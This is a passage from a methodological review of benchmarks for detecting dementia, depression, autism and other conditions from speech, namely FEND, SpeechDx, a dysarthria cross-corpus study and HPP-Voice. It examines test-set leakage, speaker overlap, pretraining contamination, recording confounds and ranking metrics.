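A second earlier study shows how much the classifier can matter. In *HAFFormer*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a compact network for long recordings and trained it on frozen XLS-R embeddings of the ADReSS-M data. It classified 38 of the 46 Greek speakers correctly, compared with 32 for FEND's standard classifier with the same encoder. The 38 is the best result from 24 combinations of building blocks scored on the Greek test set, so it is partly due to luck, but even the worst combination classified 33 correctly.

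The fixed recipe seems to have failed for MFM, one of the methods that combine speech and text. MFM gave everyone the same label on ADReSS, DAIC-WOZ, MODMA and the French autism set, although it scored 92.1% on D-VLOG. Three other methods classified 41 of the 48 ADReSS test participants correctly from the same embeddings, so the embeddings cannot explain MFM's low score there, which reflects a network that did not train properly.

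FEND's recipe may also have lowered Whisper's results. The medium version was the best of 15 speech models on the PREPARE dementia recordings but ranks 13th of 15 on dementia in FEND. This is only a hint, because the data differ as well as the recipe. In FEND, the medium version also trails the small version on all three conditions, which contradicts FEND's conclusion that larger models consistently do better.

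Thorough tuning would mostly fit noise on datasets this small, as it would in the Parkinson's benchmark. A compromise would be to try the same few learning rates for every model and choose among them by cross-validation on the training participants. Until someone does this, FEND's scores measure each pretrained model together with one particular classifier, and small differences in score are weak evidence that one pretrained model is better than another.

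### Speech against text

The table gives weighted F1 in percent, averaged over the datasets for each condition. The last row covers only the Dutch autism set, ASDBank.

| Condition | Average speech model | Best speech model | Average language model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia (5 datasets) | 70.5 | WavLM-Large, 75.6 | 73.4 | E5-Base, 75.9 |
| Depression (6 datasets) | 76.6 | WavLM-Large, 81.2 | 76.7 | mGTE-Base, 80.3 |
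| Autism (2 datasets) | 77.5 | WavLM-Large, 88.7 | Dutch only | Dutch only |
| Autism, Dutch only | 66.5 | WavLM-Large, 81.5 | 65.3 | Qwen2.5-7B, 76.3 |

WavLM-Large is the best speech model for all three conditions, which is the most consistent result in the benchmark. The differences between speech and text models are small for dementia and negligible for depression.

FEND concludes that speech models detect autism far better than text models, with average scores of 77.5 and 65.3, but these averages come from different data. The text average leaves out the French dataset because the children often said the same sentences whatever their diagnosis, so their transcripts cannot separate the groups. The speech average includes it, and nearly every model did well on it. On the Dutch dataset, where both kinds of model were tested, the gap is about one point instead of 12, and the best speech model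 beats the best language model by only two test items.

A model can also have a high average score while failing to detect the illness. WavLM-Large's 81.2% for depression includes a perfect score on CMDC, where the test set has 18 people. It detected two of the 12 depressed people in DAIC-WOZ and one of the 11 in the Chinese corpus EATD. Its weighted F1 on EATD was still 82.5% because 68 of the 79 people there are healthy. Labelling everyone healthy, as ten of the 15 speech models did, gives 79.6%.

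The team's clearest example of a language effect is E5-Large, a text model trained mainly on English. Its weighted F1 was 87.3% on ADReSSo (62 of 71 correct) but 61.2% on ADReSS-M (29 of 46 correct), where the test speakers are Greek. The multilingual version, mE5-Large, reached 72.3% on the Greek speakers. The team concludes that a language model has to cover the language of the test.

This is plausible, but the scores support it only weakly. The smaller English model E5-Base reached 69.4% on the Greek test, compared with 62.4% for the multilingual mGTE-Base. The best speech model on Greek was a version of HuBERT trained on Chinese. E5-Large also scored highest of the language models on EATD, which is in Chinese. The Greek test also uses a different picture and has a different age balance, so language may not be the only reason for the drop. None of FEND's models classified more than 34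 of the 46 Greek speakers correctly, which matches the simple 2023 baseline from Luz and colleagues, though that baseline also used age and gender.

### Combining speech and text

A patient may pause a lot and choose vague words, so a model that uses both the audio and the transcript could do better than a model that uses only one of them. FEND combined the embeddings of WavLM-Large and E5-Large using eight published fusion methods of two kinds.

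Four methods keep the order of events. The team shortened each recording and its transcript to 200 steps of 128 numbers, and each method then relates the two sequences. In MulT, for example, each step of the audio draws on the most relevant parts of the transcript, and vice versa. The other four methods start from one summary of the audio and one of the text. The tensor fusion network (TFN) multiplies each of the 128 numbers in one summary by each of the 128 in the other. The classifier can use these 16,384 products to learn, for example, that a pause pattern matters only together with certain words. LMF approximates this calculation with far fewer parameters, and the attention method learns how much weight to give each input.

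In FEND, fusion gave a small average gain for depression and none for dementia, although the abstract says it excels for both. For depression, the attention method averaged 82.0%, compared with 81.2% without fusion. For dementia, the best fusion method averaged 74.8%, compared with 75.6% for WavLM-Large alone. For autism, the best fusion method, MulT, scored 86.4%, compared with 88.7% for speech alone.

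The claim that fusion beats the best single model rests on individual datasets, where the team took the highest of eight fusion scores. The winning method changes between datasets, and Graph-MFN tied for first place on ADReSS but came last on Pitt, so choosing the winner by its test score favors lucky results. Even then, the gains are tiny. The best fusion method classified only one more recording correctly than the best single model on both Pitt (139 vs. 138 of 165) and D-VLOG (176 vs. 175 of 189). On ADReSS, the team compares fusion's 85.4% with 83.3% for E5-Large, which they call the best single model, but their own results include 87.5% for wav2vec 2.0 Large.

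The choice of text model may have lowered the fusion scores. The team picked E5-Large as the best language model over all conditions, but Qwen2.5-7B has a higher average weighted F1 over the 12 datasets with text results (77.1% against 75.6%). On the Dutch autism dataset, Qwen2.5-7B leads by 14 points.

FEND attributes its weak fusion results to modality imbalance. A network trained on two inputs at once learns faster from the easier one. Once the network's errors are small, little signal remains to improve the part that processes the other input, and the combined model can perform worse than a model using only the better input. FEND tests two remedies. OGM-GE slows learning from the dominant input by shrinking its training signal, and adds noise to help the model generalise. PMR speeds up learning from the weaker input by pulling its embeddings towards a typical example of each class.

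Both remedies improved the scores on most of the datasets where fusion had failed, including ADReSS-M, and beat the best single model there. But the team also changed the network that processes the embeddings to Dong and colleagues' HAFFormer, which had already done much better than FEND's standard classifier on ADReSS-M. Running HAFFormer with simple fusion alone and then with each remedy would separate the effect of the remedies from that of the new network. On ADReSS-M, it would also make sense to replace E5-Large with a multilingual text model before concluding that the training was unbalanced.

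### Counting the test participants from the scores

FEND's description lists 387 speakers and 168 test items for E-DAIC, while other studies have 275 speakers and 56 test participants. FEND's accuracies suggest that the team tested on 56 items. Accuracy on a test set of n items must be a whole number divided by n, and all 36 E-DAIC accuracies (15 speech models, 13 language models and eight fusion methods) are multiples of 1/56. With 168 items, about two thirds of them should have fallen between these values.

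The same calculation shows a mismatch for six of the 13 datasets.

| Dataset | Test items listed | Test items that fit the accuracies | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 47 | 35 | Scores come from the validation set |
| E-DAIC | 168 | 56 | Scores come from the validation set |
| D-VLOG | 212 | 189 | 100 of the 961 videos were unavailable |
| MODMA | 16 | 96 | Perhaps six recordings per person |
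| ASDBank | 26 | 38 | Unknown |
| TAUKADIAL | 121 | 120 | Counting error |

TAUKADIAL is also listed with 508 speakers, but it has 169, so the description seems to count its 507 recordings instead.

The two English interview corpora matter most because so many papers report results on them. For E-DAIC, the accuracy figures show that the team used the development (validation) set. The development and test sets both have 56 people, but the models that called everyone healthy had an accuracy of 78.6%, which is 44 of 56. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, the development set has 44 healthy people and the test set has 39, so those models would have scored 69.6% on the test set.

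On DAIC-WOZ, the models that classified everyone as healthy scored 65.7% (23 of 35), which matches the development set of 23 healthy and 12 depressed people. *A knowledge-driven vowel-based approach of depression classification from speech using data augmentation* (2022) reports on the same set, as was usual while the test labels were unavailable. But the group behind FEND already had the test labels. In *ParaLBench*, the score for classifying everyone as healthy is 70.2% (33 of 47), which fits the real test set.

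Comparing the two benchmarks also shows that rankings on DAIC-WOZ are not very informative. In FEND, WavLM-Base and HuBERT-Large are nearly tied, with weighted F1 scores of 68.7% and 68.2%. In the earlier benchmark, which used the test set and a different classifier, WavLM-Base scored 76.3% and HuBERT-Large classified everyone as healthy.

FEND's E-DAIC scores are not comparable with results on the official test set. A classifier that labels everyone healthy gets a weighted F1 of 0.69 on the development set but 0.57 on the test set, a 12-point difference due only to the choice of set.

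### Which epoch the scores come from

A network's score on new people goes up and down over 80 epochs of training, so researchers normally keep the version that does best on a validation set and report its score on a separate test set. Nine of FEND's 13 datasets, including all five for dementia, have no validation set. The team's description of the training gives the number of epochs but no rule for choosing which epoch's version to test.

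The depression scores suggest that the results do not all come from the last epoch, although that would have been a fair choice. A classifier that labels everyone healthy gets a weighted F1 of 52.1% on DAIC-WOZ, 69.1% on E-DAIC and 79.6% on EATD. Of the 108 results on these three corpora, 32 match that classifier's weighted F1 exactly and none fall below it, even though many of the others have lower accuracy.

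Weak classifiers should score on both sides of that level. One that flagged eight of the 56 people in E-DAIC at random would score below it about 45% of the time. A network trained for 80 epochs on a few dozen depressed people would also normally flag somebody. Both oddities would make sense if the team kept the epoch with the highest weighted F1 on the same people whose scores they report. An untrained network often gives everyone the more common label, and if it never improves on that score, an early epoch is the one kept. This evidence is indirect, but if the explanation is right, the depression scores are somewhat too high, and more so for models whose scores fluctuate more during training.

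There is no such clue in the dementia scores, because the groups are nearly equal in size and calling everyone healthy scores only about 33%. If the team chose epochs the same way for dementia, they chose them on the test set. Leave-one-out cross-validation on the training participants, which Luz and colleagues used for their ADReSSo baseline, would avoid this without a validation set.

FEND also gives one score per model, and each is consistent with a whole number of correct answers, so the scores probably come from single runs. Readers can't tell how much a score would change with another random seed. Repeating the experiments would require the rule for choosing the epoch and lists of the participants in the test sets the team made for Pitt, MODMA, CMDC and ASDBank.

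### Does the Pitt split keep speakers apart?

The team split 549 Pitt recordings from 292 people into 384 for training and 165 for testing, but does not say whether all of a person's recordings went to the same side. Some people have as many as five recordings. *Multimodal Inductive Transfer Learning for Detection of Alzheimer's Dementia and its Severity* (2020) reports 242 recordings from 99 controls and 255 from 168 patients in its version of the corpus, so the controls have more recordings per person.

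The team appears to have split the recordings rather than the people, since 30% of 549 recordings is 164.7 and the test set has 165. If the team had picked 30% of the people, the number of test recordings would have depended on how often each person came back, and it would have been exactly 165 only about one time in twenty.

If the split was by recording, then with at most five recordings per person, between 58% and 66% of the test recordings would come from someone who is also in the training set. The same problem may affect other work on these data. *Reformulating NLP tasks to Capture Longitudinal Manifestation of Language Disorders* (2023), which trained on ADReSS and Pitt transcripts, warns that its test set may include people from the training set.

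The leak probably affects FEND's scores less than it affected those in the DAIC-WOZ experiment, where fine-tuning made it much worse. This is because FEND's encoders are frozen, a person's Pitt recordings come from different visits, and the best speech model reaches only 83.5%. But the score still doesn't measure how well a model works on new people.

### Thirteen datasets, ten groups of speakers

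ADReSS and ADReSSo consist of recordings from Pitt, and E-DAIC includes every DAIC-WOZ interview. FEND's 13 datasets therefore cover ten separate groups of speakers.

The repeats give some people extra weight in the averages. Three of the five dementia scores come from Pitt speakers, who are also the easiest to classify. Counting those three scores as one lowers WavLM-Large's average from 75.6% to 71.3% but hardly changes the ranking. E5-Base is still slightly ahead of WavLM-Large, and both are ahead of the other models.

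The overlap is a bigger problem in the cross-corpus experiments, where the team trained a fusion model on one dataset and tested it on the others. They report that models trained on English datasets such as Pitt, ADReSS and DAIC-WOZ generalise well, with weighted F1 scores mostly above 70% to 80%, which they attribute to the shared language and task. Shared recordings could also explain these scores. A training set with 70% of Pitt would contain about 34 of the 48 ADReSS test recordings and about 50 of the 71 from ADReSSo, in a less processed form and with the same diagnoses. Training on ADReSS-M and testing on ADReSSo is worse still, because ADReSS-M includes all 71 test recordings.

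The interviews overlap in the same way. Ringeval and colleagues put only software-run interviews into the E-DAIC test set, so all 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews are in the training and development sets. Only 30 interviews in those two sets were software-run, so at least 133 of the 163 training interviews come from DAIC-WOZ. A model trained on E-DAIC and tested on DAIC-WOZ has probably trained on many of the people it is tested on. The description of the cross-corpus experiments does not mention removing any participants.

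Results were much worse when the speakers were new. Models trained on MODMA did badly on every other depression corpus, and transfer between the French and Dutch autism sets was so poor that the team left it out of its figure. These tests also changed the language or task, so the failures don't prove that the good English results came from overlap. Some transfer between English picture descriptions is real, since a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on Pitt also worked on the independent Lu corpus. Adding a corpus like Lu to FEND would help distinguish transfer from overlap.

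## SpeechDx: 12 audio encoders on 27 tasks

FEND covers dementia, depression and autism. SpeechDx, which Bhalla and colleagues released in June 2026, adds slurred speech, stuttering, voice disorders and COVID-19. It compares 12 encoders on 27 tasks from 12 public corpora, using only audio. Clinical corpora are small and expensive to label, so researchers would save a lot of work if one encoder's embeddings were useful for many conditions.

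The idea for SpeechDx comes from two general benchmarks. SUPERB gave speech researchers a shared set of tasks, such as recognising words and telling speakers apart, and HEAR did the same for encoders of sound in general. Earlier tests of encoders designed for health were narrower. WavRx, for example, was tested on six datasets and four illnesses.

### The corpora

Berisha and Liss divide speaking into three stages: deciding what to say, putting it into words and saying it. Bhalla and colleagues split the last stage in two and sort the corpora by the stage each condition mainly disrupts.

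| Stage | Corpora | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to say | E-DAIC (depression), RAVDESS and IEMOCAP (emotions) | 6 |
| Putting it into words | ADReSS-M (Alzheimer's disease), AphasiaBank (aphasia) | 3 |
| Saying it: muscles and nerves | TORGO and UA-Speech (dysarthria), MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's disease), KSoF-C (stuttering) | 9 |
| Saying it: breath and vocal folds | COVID-19 Sounds and Coswara (COVID-19 and its symptoms), AVFAD (voice disorders) | 9 |

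Four of the six tasks in the first group involve no illness. Their goal is to identify which emotion an actor is expressing, or whether that emotion is negative. RAVDESS has 24 actors who all speak the same two sentences, and IEMOCAP has ten actors.

All 37 speakers in KSoF-C stutter and have had speech therapy, so "disfluency detection" means separating their fluent three-second clips from the others. The classes in E-DAIC are split 24% to 76%, which matches the 66 depressed participants in the distributed labels but not the 86 in the corrected ones. The benchmark therefore probably includes the known labelling errors.

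### One protocol for every encoder

After the usual resampling and normalisation, Bhalla and colleagues add silence to recordings that are too short for an encoder and split those that are too long into non-overlapping chunks. They average the frozen encoder's output over time and across chunks, then train a linear probe on the result. For a 16-minute interview, this average combines everything the person said and loses the order of events and most of the detail about pauses.

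SpeechDx also trains on altered copies of each recording, with added background noise, added echo and a speed change of up to 10%. Most recordings get three such copies. The test audio stays unaltered.

For each encoder and task, SpeechDx tries five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and keeps the one that performs best on validation data. This improves on FEND's single learning rate.

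SpeechDx uses official data splits where possible. It replaces the leaking COVID-19 Sounds split with one that has 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, with similar proportions of each label, sex and age in each part where possible.

Thirteen of the 27 tasks have too few speakers for this and use five-fold cross-validation. In these tasks, the training and test parts together contain every speaker, so the validation data must come from one of them. Bhalla and colleagues don't specify which. If it comes from the test part, the scores for these tasks are slightly too high.

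The published intervals also come in two kinds, which look alike in the results. On the 14 tasks with a fixed test set, they are 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. On the other 13, they are the mean plus or minus one standard deviation across the five folds.

Neither kind shows how much a score would change with another random seed. Bhalla and colleagues say that training every model several times would take too much computing. But extracting the embeddings, which took 288 GPU-hours, only has to happen once. All the probes took about 20 hours, so five repeats would take about four days.

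### Mean reciprocal rank

Some SpeechDx tasks use AUC, where higher is better. Others predict a severity score and use the mean absolute error, where lower is better. These can't be averaged, so Bhalla and colleagues rank the encoders on each task and summarise the ranks:

mean reciprocal rank = (1/rank on task 1 + 1/rank on task 2 + …) / number of tasks

An encoder that came first on every task would score 1. The table applies the formula to four encoders on two of the tasks, using their ranks among all 12. The tasks are predicting the PHQ-8 total in E-DAIC and separating negative emotions from the rest in RAVDESS. In the table, Qwen3 is the part of a speech generator that compresses audio, and AudioMAE is an encoder for general sound.

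| Encoder | PHQ-8 error | Rank | Emotion AUC | Rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emotion2vec+ | 5.40 | 7 | 0.98 | 1 | (1/7 + 1)/2 = 0.57 |
| AudioMAE | 5.27 | 1 | 0.71 | 8 | (1 + 1/8)/2 = 0.56 |
| Qwen3 | 5.31 | 2 | 0.78 | 3 | (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 0.42 |
| Whisper | 5.34 | 4 | 0.82 | 2 | (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.38 |

The top two encoders get nearly the same score, although their leads differ greatly in size. On emotions, emotion2vec+ is ahead of the next encoder by 0.16 in AUC. On depression, AudioMAE is ahead by 0.04 points on a 24-point questionnaire, and the interval around its error runs from 4.31 to 6.30. All 12 encoders have errors between 5.27 and 5.46 on this task, so their order is probably close to random, but first place still counts as 1 in the score.

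The score also depends on which other encoders are compared. Without emotion2vec+, Whisper would rank first on emotions and AudioMAE would move up from eighth to seventh. Whisper's score would rise to 0.63, overtaking AudioMAE's, which would be 0.57.

Every task has equal weight, so a corpus with many tasks has more influence on the ranking. MDVR-KCL has 37 people and supplies four tasks, one for detecting Parkinson's disease and three for predicting severity scores. AST, an image-recognition network adapted to sound, came first on all four. Its overall score is 0.37, and without these tasks it would be about 0.26.

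At least one of those four wins means little. The task is to predict a rating of speech problems from 0 to 3, and the average rating is 0.34, so always predicting 0 would give an average error of 0.34. AST's error was 0.33, and the other 11 encoders did worse than always predicting 0.

The errors for the Hoehn and Yahr stage are hard to believe. The stage averages 1.10, and most of the recordings come from healthy people, so the best fixed answer is 0, which would give an error of 1.10. Yet all 12 encoders had errors below 0.5, including wav2vec 2.0, whose AUC for detecting Parkinson's disease in the same recordings was 0.52. Perhaps Bhalla and colleagues rescaled the severity scores first, in which case the encoders did even worse on the speech rating than it seems.

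### What the encoders scored

Whisper leads overall with 0.44, followed by Qwen3 (0.40), WavLM (0.38) and AST (0.37). If the four groups of corpora were weighted equally, Whisper and Qwen3 would tie at 0.42.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that encoders with more pretraining data do better, because Whisper and Qwen3 were each trained on about five million hours of speech or more. The rest of the ranking doesn't fit this well. MMS was trained on about 500,000 hours and scored 0.21, while AST was trained on about 5,800 hours of general audio.

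The table gives the range of AUCs for eight of the tasks.

| Task | People tested | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (E-DAIC) | 56 | 0.40 | 0.65 | AST |
| Alzheimer's disease (ADReSS-M) | 46 | 0.36 | 0.75 | Whisper |
| Aphasia (AphasiaBank) | 42 | 0.67 | 0.97 | Qwen3 |
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | 15 | 0.66 | 0.91 | Whisper |
| Dysarthria (UA-Speech) | 28 | 0.82 | 0.99 | MMS |
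| Parkinson's disease (MDVR-KCL) | 37 | 0.52 | 0.82 | AST |
| COVID-19 (all of COVID-19 Sounds) | 1,061 | 0.54 | 0.70 | Whisper |
| Voice disorders (AVFAD) | 142 | 0.65 | 0.93 | WavJEPA |

The best AUC for depression has an interval of 0.47 to 0.82, so even the leading encoder may do no better than chance. Whisper's AUC did not clearly improve with more training data. It was 0.47 with an eighth of the training participants, 0.38 with a quarter, 0.39 with half and 0.55 with all of them. The E-DAIC recordings may still contain signs of depression that are lost when a whole interview is averaged.

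In the Alzheimer's task, the training recordings are in English and the test recordings are in Greek, and the validation set for choosing the settings has only eight people. Whisper did as well with an eighth of the training data (0.76) as with all of it (0.75), so more English recordings would probably not improve the Greek score. Some of the 0.75 may come from the age gap between the Greek patients and controls.

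Predicting scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination worked even less well. The scores have a standard deviation of 6.6 points across the corpus, so always predicting the mean would give a typical error of at most 6.6 on the whole corpus. On the test set, 11 of the 12 encoders had errors above 6.6. The exception was OPERA, which was trained on breathing and coughing sounds. OPERA came first on this task, tenth at detecting Alzheimer's disease and fourth at detecting aphasia. The first place accounts for most of its score of 0.45 in the language group, where Bhalla and colleagues call it competitive.

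Aphasia detection is the clearest success. Qwen3 reached an AUC of 0.97 (interval 0.92 to 1.00), and eight other encoders reached 0.92 or more. People with aphasia often struggle to find words or form sentences, so a high score is plausible. But the recordings come from five sites, and Bhalla and colleagues don't give the number of patients and controls from each. If some sites recorded mostly patients, an encoder could raise its score by recognising the site. Jouaiti and Ma found it possible to recognise the site from silence alone in the stuttering corpus UCLASS.

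The same doubt applies more strongly to TORGO and UA-Speech, where the background noise differs between patients and controls. Bhalla and colleagues cite the study that discovered this and warn that models can learn recording conditions instead of illness. But the appendices, which describe every dataset and task, contain no test on silence and no baseline that uses only age or sex. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse accent, sex or age. Adding random noise to the training recordings may weaken such a shortcut, but it would not remove the existing difference in background noise.

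Bhalla and colleagues also conclude that the stage of speech production predicts how difficult a task is, with first-stage tasks consistently hard. But only depression was really hard in that group, with an AUC of 0.55 for Whisper, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 on the four emotion tasks. Results for the last stage also vary a lot, from 0.93 for voice disorders to at most 0.79 for COVID-19. They explain that gap better by noting that volunteers recorded the COVID-19 corpora themselves on many kinds of devices.

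### When the test recordings were in the pretraining data

A speaker-independent split keeps test speakers out of the probe's training data, but the encoder may already have been trained on their recordings as part of a large audio collection. This is usually called contamination.

The clearest case in SpeechDx is emotion2vec+, an encoder designed to recognise emotions. It came first on all four emotion tasks, with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.98, but its developers had included IEMOCAP in its pretraining data. Bhalla and colleagues name this as the likely reason for its success. The encoder was trained first on speech with emotion labels and then on a larger collection that an earlier version of the model had labelled. If IEMOCAP was in the first set, the encoder was trained on its emotion labels as well as its recordings.

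That can't be the whole explanation, because on the task of telling all the emotions apart, emotion2vec+ led the next encoder by more on RAVDESS (0.09) than on IEMOCAP (0.06). Either RAVDESS was in the pretraining data too, which is possible since anyone can download it, or the encoder is good at recognising acted emotion.

The other encoders are harder to check. Whisper and Qwen3 were trained on millions of hours of audio that outsiders can't search. Most of the corpora in SpeechDx are available only on request, which makes contamination less likely, but RAVDESS, TORGO, MDVR-KCL and Coswara are public. Contamination is also less serious when the audio is unlabelled, because the encoder learns the voices without learning who is ill.

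### Training on one illness and testing on another

Bhalla and colleagues also tested how well probes transfer between corpora, using only binary tasks. They trained each probe on 80% of one corpus, validated it on the rest, and tested it on all of another corpus without further training. They grouped patients of every kind into one class and controls into the other. In the emotion corpora, they treated negative emotions as the patient class.

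For each pair of corpora, the main results show only the encoder that did best on the target corpus. The table's last column gives the best AUC from training and testing on the target corpus itself.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best encoder | AUC | Best AUC within the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Aphasia | HuBERT | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Aphasia | Alzheimer's disease | Whisper | 0.74 | 0.75 |
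| Emotions | Depression | emotion2vec+ | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | Dysarthria (UA-Speech) | Whisper | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Dysarthria (UA-Speech) | Dysarthria (TORGO) | Whisper | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Dysarthria (UA-Speech) | Parkinson's disease | AudioMAE | 0.83 | 0.82 |

These results are surprisingly good. Some transfers did better than training on the target illness, although pipelines that moved between depression corpora mostly failed. But the last two columns often cover different people. The 0.65 for depression comes from the 56 official test participants, all of whom talked to the software-run interviewer. The 0.75 comes from all 275 participants and is well inside the interval around the 0.65.

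Choosing the best of 12 encoders for each pair also raises the AUCs. If nothing about illness carried over and the encoders' AUCs scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the best of 12 would average about 0.70. The actual scatter can be at least this wide. When Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the depression and emotion corpora together and tested them on the two language disorders, five of the 12 encoders had AUCs between 0.26 and 0.33, and the best had 0.67.

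An AUC of 0.26 means that the probe gave most patients lower scores than most controls. With hundreds of test recordings, chance in who was tested cannot explain this. The probe must have learned a real difference, perhaps in the sound of the recordings or the mix of speakers, that was reversed in the new corpora. Another encoder could score well using a difference just as irrelevant to the illness, if that difference had the same direction in the training and test corpora. A researcher without labelled patients in the target corpus could not tell which encoder to pick, and the best encoder for transfer differed from the best one within the target in about half the pairs.

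Bhalla and colleagues interpret the asymmetry in transfer between dementia and aphasia as a sign that models learn broader patterns of language disruption from dementia recordings, and that these patterns also help detect aphasia. A simpler explanation is that aphasia is easier to detect. Each transfer score was within 0.03 of the best score from training on the target disorder itself, so scores seem to depend more on the target than on the source.

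There is a good clinical reason for some transfer between dementia and aphasia, since both make it hard to find words and lead to halting speech. But it is odd that HuBERT has an AUC of 0.94 on aphasia after training on dementia, when its dementia probe scored only 0.58 on the Greek dementia patients. The signs it learned may depend on English, or they may come from something the English corpora share, such as the way an interviewer takes part. Running the same transfer on silence alone would help separate these explanations.

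The transfer between TORGO and UA-Speech may come from recording conditions, since the patients' recordings are noisier than the controls' in both corpora. A probe that learned "more noise means dysarthria" from one corpus would also work on the other. Testing on a second corpus usually exposes a confound, but not one that both corpora share.

The transfer from emotion to depression is more convincing in that emotion2vec+ would have been chosen on its emotion results alone, so its AUC of 0.75 doesn't depend on seeing the depression labels. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to the larger amount of training data, 4,246 samples against 163. But the other 11 encoders trained on the same emotion clips and had AUCs between 0.38 and 0.58 on depression, so the amount of data can't be the main reason. A better guess is that emotion2vec+ represents sad or negative speech in a way that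 partly matches how depressed people talk. The reverse transfer fits this guess, since a depression probe on the same encoder separated the negative emotions in RAVDESS with an AUC of 0.93.

Transfers between groups of corpora are harder to interpret. Probes trained on the breath and voice corpora reached 0.83 on the first group and 0.88 on the language group, while transfer in the other direction never exceeded 0.60. Bhalla and colleagues infer that basic qualities of the voice help detect disorders of thought and language, and they suggest screening first with simple voice tests. But the first group has 275 depression interviews and more than 8,800 emotion clips. Unless the researchers weighted the corpora equally, the 0.83 almost entirely reflects performance on the emotion clips, and emotion2vec+ was again the encoder that achieved it.

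### Two corpora of the same illness

SpeechDx has only one Parkinson's corpus, so it can't show whether a Parkinson's classifier works on new Parkinson's recordings. Wihlborg, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Pretrained Speech Embedding Systems for Dysarthria Detection Across Heterogenous Datasets*. They compared 17 ways of turning speech into numbers, including three sets of hand-designed features, on six corpora of dysarthric speech in Slovak, Italian, Spanish, Tamil and English. They picked similar numbers of patients and controls from each corpus, matched them by age and sex where possible, and trained a random forest on each set of numbers.

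Accuracy depended more on the corpus than on the system. Most systems were more than 95% accurate on the Tamil corpus, which has 20 speakers, and less than 65% accurate on EWA, the Slovak Parkinson's corpus, which has 190. A set of 21 hand-designed features did nearly as well as the best neural networks. A corpus may be easy because its patients have severe symptoms or because their recordings differ from the controls' in some irrelevant way, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. Wihlborg and colleagues confirmed that classifiers can predict the diagnosis from the non-speech parts of TORGO and UA-Speech.

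SpeechDx measured chance level by shuffling the diagnoses among the speakers and repeating the experiment. This control reveals errors in the evaluation that would give a good score even with meaningless labels. It can't reveal a confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between the diagnosis and the recording conditions.

By their test, 94 of the 102 combinations of system and corpus were significantly better than chance. However, the test has the same weakness as Samanta's comparison of speech recognisers. It treats 20 repeated runs on the same speakers as independent, so a small advantage that depends on those particular speakers can become significant. This matters most for small corpora such as TORGO, which has 15 speakers.

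They then trained classifiers on all of one Parkinson's corpus and tested them on another. Accuracy was 79.62% within NeuroVoz, the Spanish corpus, but only 51.08% when classifiers trained on it were tested on the Slovak speakers. Accuracy was 60.27% within the Slovak corpus and 54.08% when classifiers trained on it were tested on the Spanish speakers. With equal groups, guessing gives 50%, so almost nothing the classifiers learned from one corpus transferred to the other.

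This differs sharply from SpeechDx, where a probe seemed to transfer between two different illnesses. Some of the difference comes from the scoring. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold that may not suit the new corpus, and SpeechDx shows only the best encoder. The language also changed in the Parkinson's test, but language may be part of the problem with embeddings in general. When Wihlborg and colleagues plotted the embeddings of all six corpora together, two of the four systems they show clearly separated the recordings by corpus. The corpora differ in language, speaking task and equipment, and any of these differences could be responsible.

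### One large cohort

*HPP-Voice* (Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 6,760 Hebrew-speaking adults made at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, rather than combining small public corpora. Each participant counted aloud for 30 seconds into a studio-quality microphone. The participants had also answered health questions, which gave labels for 15 conditions and habits, including asthma, smoking, anxiety and sleep apnea (repeated interruptions of breathing during sleep). Because the same laboratory recorded everyone under the same conditions, patients and controls should not differ in microphone or room.

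Krongauz and colleagues compared 15 kinds of input: embeddings from 14 neural networks and a classic hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum. Sex was an obvious confound, since every set of embeddings could predict it with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.98, so they trained and tested separately on men and women. They also built an age-only baseline and gave age to all the other classifiers, so that any gain over the baseline had to come from the voice. SpeechDx neither separates speakers by sex nor controls for age.

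The gains were small. The result for sleep apnea in men is the most reliable, because the labels come mainly from three nights of monitoring instead of from memory. The best embeddings were x-vectors, which come from a network trained to tell speakers apart. They had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for age alone and 0.56 for the spectrum summary. For asthma in men, the best network trained to tell speakers apart scored 0.61, against 0.56 for the best general speech encoder.

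The published uncertainties are too small, for the same reason as in the dysarthria study. The "± 0.03" in "0.64 ± 0.03" reflects only how much the score changed across 20 random seeds, and the significance tests compare those seeds. This makes little difference for sleep apnea. About 300 of the 1,993 men had it, which gives an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.68, still above the age-only baseline. For insomnia in men, the best AUC was 0.65, but only 1.2% of the men (about 24) reported it, so the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.77.

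Body weight could matter too. It strongly affects the risk of sleep apnea and may affect the voice, so the x-vectors could be detecting heavier men. A baseline with age and weight would test this.

Two of the 14 networks were trained on the HPP-Voice recordings. They learned, without health labels, to recognise which segments came from the same recording, and then produced embeddings for the same people. This is a mild form of contamination, and a clinic would have to retrain the network to get the same conditions for a new patient. One of the two networks beat the age baseline on sleep apnea. The x-vectors aren't affected, because their network was trained on a different collection of voices.

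Uniform recording doesn't prevent every selection problem. Krongauz and colleagues trained a classifier on 488 hand-checked files to find faulty recordings. They removed the recordings it flagged, along with repeat visits, which left 4,143 people, about 61% of those recorded. If illness made a recording more likely to be flagged, the remaining patients would be unusually healthy.

The AUCs in HPP-Voice are far below the best ones in SpeechDx, but confounds don't necessarily explain the difference. HPP-Voice excluded people with severe illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, most of its labels are self-reported, and its classifiers used only the first five seconds of counting. The conditions also differ, since aphasia and dysarthria directly disturb speech, while asthma or insomnia may hardly change it. The two studies share some encoders, including WavLM Large, so running the SpeechDx protocol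 on the sleep apnea recordings would at least show how its leading encoders perform when everyone is recorded under the same conditions.

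## Attempts to re-run published results

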